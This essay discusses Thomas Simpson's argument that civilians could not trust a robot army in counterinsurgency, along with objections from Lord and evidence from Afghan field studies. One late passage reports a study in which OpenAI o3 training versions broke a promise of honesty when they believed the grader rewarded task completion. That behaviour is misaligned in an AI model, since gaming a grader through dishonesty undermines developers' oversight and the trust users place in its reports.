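# Thomas W. Simpson's "Robots, Trust and War": why civilians might not trust a robot army

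## The article, its author and the wars it had in view

In *Robots, Trust and War* (2011), the philosopher Thomas W. Simpson argued that an army of mainly autonomous robots could not win a counterinsurgency, a war against fighters who hide among civilians and depend on their help or silence. Winning such a war requires the civilians' trust, and Simpson held that they would have no good reason to trust either the robots or the government that sent them in place of its own soldiers. He welcomed this conclusion because a government that has to risk its soldiers' lives has a strong reason to go to war only as a last resort.

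Much of the philosophical writing on armed robots is about whether it is right to let a machine kill. In *Killer Robots* (2007), which Simpson cites, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if such a machine took part in an atrocity. Simpson asks the more practical question of whether the robots would be effective.

### Simpson and the 2011 article

Simpson served with the Royal Marines from 2002 to 2007 and did tours in Northern Ireland, Baghdad and Helmand, a province in southern Afghanistan. He studied at Cambridge before and after his service. His page at Oxford's philosophy faculty lists his first degree as 1999–2002 and his doctorate as 2008–2012, so he wrote the article as a doctoral student, about four years after leaving the Marines. Microsoft Research Cambridge supported the research, and Simpson presented it at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich.

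After a research fellowship at Cambridge he moved to Oxford, where his work has continued to centre on trust. The Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford's school of public policy, lists his monograph *Trust: A Philosophical Study* (2023) and notes that he has given evidence to British parliamentary committees on drones and on autonomous weapons. He directs the school's programme on military leadership and judgment. The school appointed him its Alfred Landecker Professor of Values and Public Policy from 1 August 2025, the second person to hold the chair after Jo Wolff. He returned to armed robots after the 2011 article in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015), which argues that using them is morally permissible.

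The article appeared in a special issue of the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, for which Sullins (2011), in *Robotics*, brought together papers on machines in war and in the home. Other papers in the issue covered the morality of unmanned aircraft, the law of armed robots and the treatment of war in popular science, and one dealt with robots that look after the sick and the old.

Very little of the hardware in use at the time was autonomous. A person steered most robots from a distance, and even the most celebrated had narrow uses. *Rise of the Robots?*, a study of Western unmanned aircraft in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and 2010, concludes that they were no real competitor to crewed aircraft. They did best in uncontested skies and in campaigns dominated by counterinsurgency. Simpson was writing about the part of such campaigns that happens on the ground, so the usefulness of unmanned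 aircraft does not count against his argument.

He was also writing about military plans for robots. Sparrow had opened *Killer Robots* with the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which aimed to have a "robot army" ready by 2012, and Simpson's references include a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems up to 2034.

### What counts as a robot force

Here, a robot force is an expeditionary force made up entirely or almost entirely of autonomous robots that operate among civilians, with no human troops able to build relations with those civilians instead. "Autonomous" means that the robot's own computing determines most of what it does, not that it has free will. With a remotely operated robot, a person makes or checks the decisions.

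This leaves out the drones of the 2000s. A remotely piloted aircraft has a pilot who may be on another continent but still has motives, can show mercy and can answer for a mistake. It also stays in the air, and nobody in a village negotiates with it. Like a robot force, drones keep the side using them out of danger, so what Simpson says about the absence of risk has some bearing on them too, though what he says about the character of machines has much less.

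Mixed units can also fall outside the definition. An infantry platoon that sends a tracked robot to inspect a roadside bomb does so because its soldiers still do the talking with civilians. A battalion of robots with a dozen human officers is harder to classify. It would count as a robot force unless those officers could win over a whole district by themselves, in which case the number of machines would not matter.

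### War among the people

Simpson drew his picture of modern war largely from soldiers and their manuals, including the U.S. Army's *Counterinsurgency* (2006), usually known as FM 3-24. The Army and the Marine Corps issued it jointly while both were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. Neither had published a manual on the subject for at least twenty years. The manual defines counterinsurgency broadly, as all the military, political, economic, psychological and civic actions a government takes to try to defeat an insurgency.

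The manual's explanation of why such wars happen begins with American military strength. Opponents who met US forces in open battle, as in Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 1991 and 2003, lost within hours or days. Somali clans in 1993 and Iraqi insurgents from mid-2003 did better by operating close to civilians, where firepower and surveillance are less useful. Writers on war call this asymmetric conflict, in which the weaker side avoids the kind of fighting it would lose. Insurgents also have the advantage that they can succeed by causing disorder anywhere, while the government has to keep order everywhere. Keeping order takes a great many troops, often for years, and a public at home that will tolerate it. Simpson grants at the outset that a force that never tires and suffers no deaths has an obvious appeal under those conditions.

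The U.S. Army considers a war of this kind won when the people accept the government as legitimate and stop supporting the insurgency, whether actively or by looking away. Killing insurgents is not enough by itself. Without popular support, troops also lack the intelligence they need to find their enemy. Suppose a shopkeeper knows who buried the bomb on the road out of town. If she tells the next patrol, she could be killed after it leaves. She will tell them only if she expects the soldiers to keep her name secret, to act on the tip without destroying her neighbour's house, and to still be there next month. The manual recommends that commanders track the number and quality of tips people volunteer, as one sign of whether the campaign is working.

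"Hearts and minds," a phrase Simpson calls hackneyed, is the usual name for the doctrine that counterinsurgents win by gaining the population's trust and support. For the U.S. Army, "hearts" means persuading people that their interests lie with the government's success, and "minds" means convincing them that the force can protect them and that resistance is pointless. The Army holds that "calculated self-interest, not emotion, is what counts." Simpson means a more demanding kind of trust, in which civilians rely on soldiers to take them into account.

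The manual's practical advice, which is closer to his argument, is for units to live near the population, move on foot, sleep in villages and patrol at night. Local people then begin to see the troops as "real people they can trust and do business with", rather than as alien beings who climb out of armoured vehicles. The manual also lists the paradox that an army may become less secure the more it protects itself, because troops who stay in their compounds lose touch with the people and look frightened. The U.S. Army therefore wants risk "shared with the populace". Robots can patrol all night, but local people would meet only machines, and no soldier's life would be at risk.

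Simpson's British sources have a similar focus. He cites the Ministry of Defence's *Security and Stabilisation* (2009), a doctrine publication that the ministry replaced in 2016. Its subject is wider than insurgency. Small Wars Journal's notice of its release, *Security and Stabilisation* (2009), describes guidance for weak or failed states whose governments face anything from crime to armed revolt. Simpson also cites a book by the British general Rupert Smith, who popularised the phrase "war amongst the people". In an interview with the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Smith (2006) contrasted this with the "industrial war" of the past, in which an army won a trial of strength, broke the enemy's will and so obtained the political result it wanted. In war amongst the people, an army tries to change the intentions of both the enemy and the population it is operating among. *The Utility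 of Force* (2007), a talk at the Carnegie Council, presented the same view, that the aim of the battle is to win the people's will rather than to destroy the opponent's forces.

When a war is fought to win over the people, a great deal depends on the soldiers who meet them, and these are usually junior. A corporal's decision whether to fire into a crowd, for example, can change the course of a campaign. Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, stressed the importance of junior Marines in a 1999 article on the "strategic corporal", which Simpson cites. The Modern War Institute at West Point recounts how Krulak illustrated the idea with a fictional Corporal Hernandez in a failed state. Krulak called the setting a "three block war", because Marines might have to hand out aid, keep rival factions apart and fight a battle on the same day within three blocks of one another. *Cultivating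 Intuitive Decisionmaking*, an article from the Marine Corps Association, states that success or failure will depend more and more on the individual Marine.

Krulak's remedy was training, much of it moral. According to Defense One's *Want to Understand the Future of War?* (2018), the Marine Corps lengthened boot camp by ten days and added the Crucible, a 54-hour test in which recruits short of food and sleep learn that they will fail unless they rely on one another. Above all, Krulak wanted Marines to make better decisions and the right ethical choices under pressure. On this view, the corporal's character is part of what the army brings to the war, and Simpson asks what is left when there is no corporal.

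### Just war theory and the argument step by step

The moral side of the article draws on just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is permissible and how armies may fight it. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a report on the risks and ethics of such machines, treats the theory under its usual Latin headings: *jus ad bellum* for the decision to go to war, *jus in bello* for conduct in the fighting and *jus post bellum* for what follows. Simpson's moral conclusion belongs to *jus ad bellum*, which requires, among other things, that war be a last resort and have a reasonable probability of success. The second condition directly gives his military claim some moral weight, since a government that expects its robot force to fail should not start a counterinsurgency with it.

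The argument as a whole runs as follows.

1. Modern wars tend to be asymmetric. The weaker side hides among civilians and avoids open battle.
2. No army wins such a war without gaining the trust of the civilian population.
3. Civilians cannot rationally trust a robot force, because robots do not act from the motives of someone with a good character.
4. Civilians cannot trust the government that sends a robot force either. Such a government has put none of its own people at risk, and it can walk away at little cost.
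5. A robot force will therefore fail at counterinsurgency.
6. There is ethical reason to welcome this. When war is potentially costly, governments are more likely to keep it as a last resort.

Simpson's claim is about whether trusting robots would be reasonable on the evidence. This is consistent with the fact that frightened or charmed people may trust all sorts of things. He also does not say that robots would lose a tank battle.

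An engineer might hope to get round the third step by building robots that do have motives and a character. Simpson replies that people could then care about such a machine and hold it responsible, much as they do with a soldier. But robot armies are attractive because of the moral gain from risking machines instead of human soldiers, and that gain disappears if the machines matter as much as the soldiers do. So no robot can be expendable and also earn trust. Simpson attributes the difficulty to the absence of risk, which is also what made robots attractive.

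The worry about the government is separate, because villagers might come to trust the robots on their street and still suspect that the government that sent them will lose interest within months. Simpson thinks victory requires trust in both the force and the government behind it, so his argument needs only one of the two worries to be right. A critic has to show that both are wrong or deny that winning these wars depends on this kind of trust.

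## Can a robot be trusted, or only relied on?

Simpson's argument is compatible with civilians relying on robots as a driver relies on brakes or a patient relies on a pacemaker. His claim that civilians could not reasonably trust robots depends on what trust adds to reliance.

### Simpson's account of trust

Simpson takes from the philosopher Martin Hollis a distinction between predictive and normative trust. Predictive trust is mere reliance, the expectation that something will behave in a certain way. Normative trust means relying on an agent to take you into account when it acts, so that failure to do so counts as betrayal. Carol Lord quotes and explains this account in *Objections to Simpson's Argument in "Robots, Trust and War"* (2019), then disputes the conclusions Simpson draws from it.

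According to Lord, Simpson follows Philip Pettit in calling trust "dynamically interactive". If I show you that I am counting on you, you respond to that, whereas brakes do not grip harder because a driver is counting on them. For Simpson, trust is normative if it leaves the person who trusts open to betrayal and liable to feelings such as resentment. In *Trust* (2023), he credits Richard Holton with observing that these feelings make sense towards people but not cars.

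Simpson treats trusting as a decision about how to act, and that decision can be foolish. A sensible person therefore looks for good evidence that the other party has the right attitude, though Simpson doesn't claim that trust without such evidence is always irrational. The other party must also be competent. For example, villagers who inform on insurgents need to believe that the soldiers can defeat the insurgents.

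Simpson lists several reasons why someone might be trustworthy. One, from Russell Hardin, is self-interest. Hardin writes, in a book passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, that I trust you because you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reason to take my interests seriously. Annette Baier and Karen Jones base trust on goodwill instead. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) explains that Baier distinguishes relying on someone's goodwill from relying on their dependable habits, and that Jones adds an expectation that they will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. Simpson also takes from Holton the idea that people may do what others trust them to do because they feel they owe it.

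Simpson nevertheless ranks good character above self-interest and goodwill as a basis for trust. He defines it fairly thinly, as a stable disposition to find certain things important and the competence to act sensibly on them. Unlike a specific commitment, it covers situations that nobody specified in advance. Self-interest gives someone a reason to be trustworthy only while the relationship is worth keeping, and a soldier may feel no particular goodwill towards a village full of strangers. Goodwill may not even be necessary. In *Trust*, Simpson repeats Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who knows that their doctor finds them irritating but still trusts the doctor's professional judgment.

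### A patrol at a checkpoint

Suppose a farmer is driving his son to hospital at night, during a curfew, because the boy can hardly breathe. The soldiers at the only checkpoint have orders to turn back every car. The sergeant looks at the boy, tells a private to search the car and radios ahead to let it through, though no order provides for an exception. The farmer could have hoped for this if he believed that the sergeant cared about a child's life and understood what the curfew was for. If the sergeant had shrugged and sent them home, the farmer would have resented it in a way that he would not resent a locked gate.

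A month later, robots have replaced the patrol. Their designers heard about the boy and programmed them to let sick people through. This time the farmer is bringing diesel to the clinic, where the generator is about to run out. Insurgents also move fuel at night, so the robots have a rule against it. They follow the rule and turn him back, and the clinic goes dark. The designers can add an exception for clinics, but insurgents will learn to claim it, and the next emergency will need a different exception.

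The farmer may learn to predict the robots very well. He may even prefer them to a patrol of frightened nineteen-year-olds, since human soldiers also turn back dying children and sometimes shoot. But Simpson argues that a human patrol can at least earn the farmer's normative trust, whereas these robots cannot take him into account when their rules give the wrong answer.

### The dilemma

The checkpoint robots illustrate one half of a dilemma. Robots that only follow rules cannot act from good character. They will also sometimes produce perverse results that would count as failures of judgment in a person. Civilians therefore have no good reason to give them normative trust.

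Simpson also replies to the engineer who would give robots a character. Such robots, he argues, would no longer be expendable, so risking them in place of soldiers would lose its moral advantage. This point appears earlier in Sparrow's argument about responsibility.

Both halves of the dilemma depend on the capacity to act from good character, which is supposed to make a robot trustworthy and also make it matter morally. Lord challenges this in two ways, by looking for a basis for trust that demands less than good character and by arguing that a robot might have enough character to earn trust and still matter less than a soldier.

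### Can villagers see a soldier's character?

Lord first argues that villagers seldom have enough evidence to know that a soldier has a good character. They would have to watch him in many situations and know why he acted as he did, which military discipline makes harder to find out. The sergeant who let the farmer through may be kind, or may have been worried about an inquiry into a dead child. Lord also cites Robert Egnell's work on Afghanistan, which describes the values of the foreign coalition as "oceans apart" from those of local civilians. Civilians also don't always want soldiers to have a good character. Villagers who want insurgents shot on sight may be dismayed by a conscientious soldier who insists on taking prisoners.

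Simpson's *Trustworthiness and Moral Character* (2013) offers a reply, arguing against Hardin that self-interest cannot explain many socially important cases of trustworthiness. Self-interest is a weak basis for trust when the relationship is about to end, when nobody is likely to punish a betrayal, or when someone could gain more from a single betrayal than the relationship is worth. A soldier on an unlit road in the last week of a tour may be in that position. For evidence, Simpson says people can rely on the judgment of others or on the institutions a stranger belongs to. They may also assume ordinary decency where it is common and a mistake would not matter much.

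Lord answers that appealing to institutions only moves the problem, because a villager who accepts NATO's assurances about its soldiers needs some reason to trust NATO. Mistakes at a checkpoint can kill people, and villagers have little reason to assume that foreign troops share their standards of decency.

Lord is right that the villagers cannot just assume soldiers are decent. Still, a unit that lives in a village for months gives people a good deal to judge by, which is partly why the U.S. Army wanted troops to sleep there. Discipline hides a soldier's motives, but it is also a reason to trust the soldier, who can lose rank or go to prison, while a robot has nothing of its own to lose. If villagers judge soldiers by their self-interest rather than their character, the human patrol still has an advantage, unless the robots' commanders would be punished for what the robots did.

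Lord has a better objection, which is that Simpson's definition is too thin. If good character is only a stable disposition to find certain things important, plus the competence to act sensibly on them, robots might already have it, since programmers can give them a few values and a way to rank them. If Simpson also requires soldiers to hold the values that matter to the villagers, foreign soldiers may fail the test too. Simpson could reply that a robot that ranks one rule above another is not acting sensibly when neither rule fits the case. That reply is fair, but it makes the difference between the sergeant and the robots largely a matter of competence, which engineers can hope to improve.

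### Trust in a role, and trust in appearances

Lord's alternative to basing trust on character comes from the philosopher Zac Cogley, who holds that trust can rest on a relationship in which one party feels entitled to the other's consideration. Lord gives the example of a customer who trusts her regular mechanic to fix her car because he is competent and has taken on the job. She would feel betrayed if he did it badly, but she doesn't need to know whether he is a good man in general. Even a bank robber can trust an accomplice on this basis. Likewise, the farmer might trust robots as checkpoint guards if he had evidence that they would do what guards ought to do.

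An obvious objection is that this is still only reliance, because nobody has a properly interactive relationship with a robot. Lord accepts this for now, but expects that whether it remains true will depend on how robots develop. But the mechanic knows that his customer is counting on him, could cheat, and has reasons not to. If none of this were true, a customer whose car broke down again would be disappointed but would have no one to feel betrayed by. Both sides can also describe a car repair beforehand, whereas the farmer most needs to trust the guards when something happens that nobody thought to include in the description of their job.

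Lord goes further and suggests that robots may not need any particular capacities to be trusted. Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers while denying that computers have human traits. Owners respond emotionally to Roomba vacuum cleaners. ELIZA, an early chatbot, did little more than rephrase users' statements back to them, yet its creator found his secretary telling it personal secrets. Mark Coeckelbergh adds that we never see other people's motives either, only their behaviour.

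These cases show that people do trust machines, but Simpson asks whether they would be right to. The secretary, for example, was wrong to think that ELIZA understood her. Lord concedes that trusting a robot could seem reasonable to civilians on the evidence they have and still be unwise, because the real risks of complex military systems are hidden. Coeckelbergh's comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the farmer has some reason to read the sergeant's face as he would a neighbour's, but a manufacturer may have designed the robot's face to win him over.

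### Does a trustworthy robot have to matter as much as a soldier?

Lord's most promising objection is that moral status may come in degrees. A robot that could value a few things within its role, and be loyal to the people it served, would have some moral status, but less than a being that could value many things fully. If villagers could trust such a robot in its role, the army would keep part of the moral advantage of using robots.

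Military dogs are a rough illustration. A handler trusts the dog and grieves if it dies, but most people would still send the dog ahead of the handler to look for a bomb. So a creature can deserve some trust without mattering as much as a soldier. But nobody would let a dog decide about the diesel. The more unexpected situations a robot has to judge, the closer it must come to good character in the full sense, and the smaller the moral advantage of risking it instead of a soldier. Lord has shown that the choice is not all or nothing, which defeats the dilemma as Simpson states it. Whether any robot could be good enough for the village and still expendable remains open.

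Simpson also assumes that whatever makes a robot trustworthy makes its destruction a serious moral loss. This may not hold for a machine that gives proper weight to the villagers' interests but cannot suffer, and that engineers can restore from a copy after a bomb destroys it. Villagers might reasonably hold it to account and yet not think the bomb had killed anyone. Simpson would need a separate argument that no such machine is possible.

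### Evidence and social norms in Simpson's later work

In *Trust*, Simpson gives up on finding one definition of trust. Ruthless businessmen who fix prices together trust one another without goodwill, and a two-year-old trusts her father to make breakfast without a notion of obligation. Simpson asks instead what reasons people have to trust, and answers that trust should normally follow the evidence, especially when the outcome matters more than the relationship, as it does for the farmer. This calls for only a thin kind of trustworthiness, in which a person does what others trusted them to do, for whatever reason, and does not have to be virtuous.

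This brings Simpson closer to Lord's mechanic, but it does not clearly mean that robots can be trusted. He thinks that the various kinds of trust derive from one basic idea, reliance on other people's free cooperation. Obedience under threat is not free cooperation, and presumably neither is the behaviour of a machine that has no choice.

Character also remains important. Simpson (2024), in *Trust and the Rule of Law*, describes trustworthiness as a disposition to keep commitments across a range of circumstances. In his example, a man who drops everything for a cinnamon bun, and keeps an appointment only because his route happens not to pass the bakery, is hardly trustworthy. The disposition shows only when a person would gain by breaking a commitment, so others usually have to infer it from a track record, testimony or membership of a trustworthy group.

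For Simpson, a social norm that people keep their commitments makes it reasonable to trust strangers by default. The norm is "embedded" when most people comply and the pressures that sustain it are at least as strong as those that wear it down. Demanding norms need real penalties as well as disapproval. Members of one group may have no assurance that another group will enforce the norm, but a law that binds both groups can provide that assurance.

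This makes the sergeant's private motives matter less to the farmer, and makes the army's treatment of soldiers who abuse villagers matter more. Nobody can shame or imprison a robot, but a court could penalise its commanders or order the army to withdraw it. Robots might even offer better evidence than soldiers in one respect. If they all run the same software, one robot's good record is evidence of how the others will behave, at least until the next update, whereas villagers have to get to know new people each time the soldiers rotate.

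Pozzi (2024), in *On the normality of trust*, objects that Simpson's book pays too little attention to distrust, and to people who, because of structural inequality, don't normally see commitments kept. Villagers in a counterinsurgency may well be such people, and they might start by distrusting both soldiers and robots.

### Recent arguments over trustworthy AI

Many of the same points arise in the wider debate about AI. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European expert group that wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI, has called trustworthy AI a category mistake, which *Keep Trusting* disputes. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) applies Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal. A robot can disappoint because it malfunctions or because people overestimated it. The paper argues that betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm, so people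 only rely on robots. This definition is too strict, since a sentry who falls asleep betrays his comrades without meaning to harm them. But the sentry knew they were depending on him, and a malfunctioning robot has no such knowledge, so it does not betray anyone even under a looser definition.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) objects to placing any trust in the machine. Trust involves expectations about motives, character and responsibility, and calling machines trustworthy can obscure who should answer for them. On this view, the farmer's relationship at the robot checkpoint is with the developers and the army that deployed the robots.

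Defenders of trustworthy AI usually ask for less than Simpson does. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines a system's trustworthiness as its capability to uphold predefined commitments. That definition would suit a medical scanner, but Simpson ranks character first because nobody can define every commitment beforehand. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), on AI as a source of knowledge, adds virtuous behaviour to competence and falsifiability.

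*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) challenges Simpson more directly. It describes an artificial agent that learned moral reasons from a separate "moral judge" module and then consistently acted on the obligations it derived. The paper counts the agent as morally trustworthy because it combines reliable competence with a reliable willingness to follow moral reasons. This assumes that the judge's reasoning is sound. The agent's willingness is also enforced by its design. Even so, the agent does more than match a situation to a fixed list, and its users can inspect its reasoning, whereas the farmer cannot inspect the sergeant's.

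Some of the disagreement is about words. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) traces the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to four different worldviews. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to separate trust in a system's performance (that it is reliable and capable) from moral trust (that it is sincere and ethical). A regular unit fighting another army might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would not. A counterinsurgent force needs both kinds of trust, so a good safety record would address only part of the farmer's worry.

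Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, make a similar distinction for soldiers. Soldiers need to know only what their equipment will do, but they need to know why a comrade acts, because battle brings situations that training did not cover. An autonomous weapon fits neither case well, and they conclude that, for near-future systems, more autonomy may mean less trust. They suggest giving such weapons specialist handlers, as armies do with animals, and Wood develops the same idea. Handlers could help soldiers who work with robots every day, but they would not help villagers who had only robots to deal with.

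Simpson's picture of robots that only follow rules is also out of date. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that static rules cannot cope with the variety of human behaviour, in war or elsewhere, so robots that work among people must learn. Current AI systems do learn dispositions that nobody wrote down as rules, and some developers train for character. But training can instil a different disposition from the one intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about what its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewarded, and then a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed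 the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one with the intended motives. Lord's doubt about whether the sergeant was kind or merely afraid of an inquiry therefore also applies to trained machines, and the farmer cannot run experiments like these on them.

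## Do civilians need to trust the force, and does sparing soldiers lose that trust?

Simpson assumes that no army wins a counterinsurgency unless civilians trust both the force and the government behind it. If he is wrong, a robot force might win without that trust. Lord accepts the premise for the sake of argument, but notes that Robert Egnell, writing about Afghanistan in 2010, complained of a "staggering lack of empirical evidence" that winning hearts and minds works at the strategic level. Researchers have since surveyed Afghan villagers, run experiments and counted tips, and most of their findings support a weaker premise than Simpson's.

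### Support for the coalition in Afghanistan

Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, measured Afghan villagers' support for the Taliban indirectly, because answering a direct question honestly could get them killed. They asked men about policy reforms, randomly telling some that the Taliban backed a reform, telling others that ISAF, the NATO-led coalition, backed it, and mentioning no endorsement to the rest. If men liked a reform better when told that the Taliban backed it, the difference was a measure of support for the Taliban. The survey covered 204 villages in five mainly Pashtun provinces, where the insurgency was strongest.

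Harm by ISAF reduced support for ISAF and increased support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for ISAF. An earlier version of the paper, by Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), reports that 37% of the 2,754 men interviewed said ISAF had harmed them or their families in the past year, and 33% said the same of the Taliban. To explain the uneven effect on support, the researchers argue that people excuse violence by their own side as forced on it by circumstances, but take violence by outsiders as a sign of what the outsiders are like. A foreign robot force would face the same disadvantage. It might be worse off if villagers took each accident as proof that the foreigners did not care enough to come themselves.

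These results fit Simpson's argument because they suggest that a foreign army can lose people's support much faster than its enemy can. Other results fit it less well. According to Hanson's *Hearts and Minds in Afghanistan*, a summary of the same research, Afghans who had dealt with ISAF soldiers were no more likely to support the coalition than those who had not, so contact with human soldiers did not by itself win people over.

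An apology may have done more. Victims whom ISAF soldiers had approached with a formal apology and compensation supported the coalition nearly as much as people it had never harmed. This is weak evidence, because only 16% of victims had received such a visit and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. It is also unclear how much of their support was due to the apology rather than the money. But if the apology mattered, a robot force would need to send a person to make it, because a machine cannot feel sorry.

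Money alone has a poor record of winning civilian support or reducing violence. Lyall, Zhou and Imai, in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (2020), ran a randomised trial of job training and cash payments with 2,597 young people in Kandahar. The training improved their livelihoods modestly and had little effect on which side they supported. Child, in *Hearts and minds cannot be bought*, found that reconstruction spending by US commanders between 2005 and 2009 had no discernible effect on violence. So if civilians did not trust a government's robots, the government could not count on aid to make up for it.

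Much of the older research is hard to use here because researchers never measured what civilians thought. Poulter (2026), in a doctoral thesis on aid in Afghanistan, objects that researchers have often taken a fall in violence as evidence that attitudes had improved. Violence can also fall because people are frightened or because the insurgents have moved elsewhere.

### Winning without popular support

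Hazelton, in *The Hearts and Minds fallacy* (2017), argues that popular support matters little in defeating insurgencies. She says governments win by making deals with rival elites such as warlords, controlling civilians by force to cut off the insurgents' supplies, and then breaking the insurgents' will and ability to fight. Elites are more likely than civilians to know which insurgent leaders have fallen out, although civilians may know where they last saw a fighter.

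Hazelton tests this on campaigns that supporters of the hearts-and-minds approach regard as models. In Malaya, where Britain fought communist and nationalist insurgents from the 1940s to 1960, she finds limited reform, considerable force against civilians and deals with elites. She finds much the same in Dhofar, in Oman, with somewhat more effort to spare civilians. El Salvador fits her theory less well. Its government used force against civilians and reformed little, but it made fewer deals with elites than the theory predicts, and the war ended in a negotiated settlement.

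Hazelton chose only successful campaigns, so she can show that governments have won without broad support, but not that coercion is why they won. Other governments may have been just as brutal and lost. Still, if she is right about even one of these campaigns, Simpson's premise does not hold in every case. Robots might be quite good at herding civilians into guarded settlements, but that is not a reason to use them.

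Hazelton also warns against generalising from Iraq and Afghanistan, where tens of thousands of foreign troops stayed for years. Her warning matters for counterinsurgency in general but much less for Simpson, because his robot force would be a foreign army of this kind. Such a force would still face his worry about commitment if it used Hazelton's methods, since a warlord who changes sides needs to know that his new patron will still be there next year.

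### Tips without trust

The premise is more convincing as a claim about information. Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025), in *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, analysed declassified military records from Afghanistan, including 97,006 intelligence reports from civilians. They looked at week-to-week changes within districts and controlled for recent fighting. When a district had more insurgent attacks that killed or injured civilians, people there gave the security forces more information the following week. The effect was small, at 0.03 of a standard deviation, but the researchers estimate that troops found and cleared one more roadside bomb for every twelve tips about bombs.

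They could not obtain the military's records of civilians harmed by foreign or government forces, so they cite earlier research on Iraq by Condra and Shapiro, who found that insurgent violence in a district fell in the week after insurgents hurt civilians there and rose after American or Iraqi forces did. This is consistent with civilians helping the other side to punish whoever hurt them, though Condra and Shapiro did not observe the tips.

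The Afghan findings are awkward for Simpson because they suggest that people can help an army they don't support. Taliban violence did not make Pashtun villagers support ISAF, but insurgent violence did make Afghans inform. The two studies covered different areas and measured different things. Wright and colleagues also quote an account of informers in Northern Ireland who acted out of spite, desperation, ideology or self-preservation, none of which requires believing that the soldiers have good character.

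An informer must rely on the army to handle her tip safely, but predictive trust is enough for that. How she contacts the army also matters. In Iraq many people used telephone hotlines, which a robot force could run as easily as any other force. In Afghanistan, Wright and colleagues report, much of the information came through local contacts. If an elder will talk only to an officer he has known for months, an army without officers would lose his information.

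Obedience is easier to get than information. Drivers will stop at a checkpoint if the guards are armed, but may tell them nothing. HDIAC's *Robot Peacekeepers*, an article from a US defence information centre, describes experiments that measured trust and compliance separately. Participants walked through a virtual market to buy goods from 18 vendors, and on the way a robot with a non-lethal weapon demanded a personal item. They took longer to decide whether to obey robots that carried pepper spray, but trusted those robots more. The first year's 153 participants came from the United States, China, Japan and Israel, and they risked losing only virtual belongings. The article describes no comparison with human peacekeepers, so we can't tell from it whether robots would do worse than people.

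Civilians' trust in soldiers can also differ from their trust in the soldiers' government. Lord argues that people's view of the whole force may matter more than how individual soldiers behave, because the force and its government set the aims and the rules. Lord also suggests that other organisations could do the aid work and the persuading, in which case civilians might only need to find the troops predictable.

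Simpson's premise therefore needs to be weaker. A counterinsurgent needs enough civilians to think that helping is reasonably safe and worth the risk, whatever they think of the soldiers' character. This makes his argument about robots and good character less important, and his worry about the government's commitment more important.

### Why a village might care who is at risk

Helping a foreign army is dangerous even while the army is there. Princeton University's *Winning 'hearts and minds' in Afghanistan carries risks for civilians* (2017) reports that insurgents were more likely to attack villages whose residents supported the international forces. If the army leaves, those residents have nobody to protect them.

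Simpson's worry about commitment, as Lord reports it, is partly about sunk costs. A government that sends expendable robots has invested little in the war, so it can leave easily. Sending soldiers is a costly signal, which shows resolve because a government without resolve would be unlikely to send them. Once some of them have died, leaving may also become harder, because politicians have to explain what the deaths were for.

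Suppose a villager knows where the insurgents keep their explosives. Using made-up figures that are not Simpson's, say she gains 20 units of safety and prospects if she tells the force and it stays, and loses 40 if she tells and it leaves. If she says nothing, she neither gains nor loses. If the chance that the force stays is *p*, her expected gain from informing is 20*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is more than two thirds.

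At first, she thinks the foreign government is equally likely to be committed, in which case it will stay, or uncommitted, in which case it will leave. Suppose that committed governments send soldiers to wars like hers 80% of the time and uncommitted ones 20% of the time, and otherwise send nobody. When she sees soldiers, her estimate of the chance that the government is committed rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. Informing is now worth 8, so she talks.

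Suppose that only robots are available, and that they are so cheap that both kinds of government send them equally often. Even if the robots work flawlessly, seeing them doesn't help her tell which kind of government sent them, so she has no reason to rely on it. The chance stays at 50% and informing is worth −10, so she doesn't inform and the explosives stay where they are.

### Cheap enough to stay

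Lord replies that the lack of casualties could just as well be a sign that the force will stay. Voters at home press a government to withdraw when soldiers die, but not when robots are destroyed. Suppose, in the villager's case, that robots are so easy to keep in place that even an uncommitted government leaves them there 70% of the time. She still cannot tell which kind of government she is dealing with, but the chance that the force stays is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%. Informing is worth 11, more than it was with the soldiers. She would inform as long as uncommitted governments stayed more than a third of the time.

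Simpson could answer that the example favours robots too much, because governments will usually be able to choose between robots and soldiers. Suppose committed governments still send soldiers 80% of the time and uncommitted ones 20%, and both now send robots in the remaining cases. The chance that a government is committed then falls to 20% if it sends robots. Even so, if uncommitted governments keep their robots in place 70% of the time, there is a 76% chance that the force stays, and the villager should still talk. So Simpson can be right that sending robots reveals a lack of commitment but still be wrong about what the villager should do.

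The weak point in Lord's reply is that robots can stay in a village without protecting it. A government that leaves its robots in place because they cost little may not repair them, send more when the insurgents attack, or risk a crisis with a neighbouring country for the villager's sake. In that case she will not get her 20 even if the robots never leave. Soldiers in the village give their government a reason to defend it, because an attack on the village is also an attack on them.

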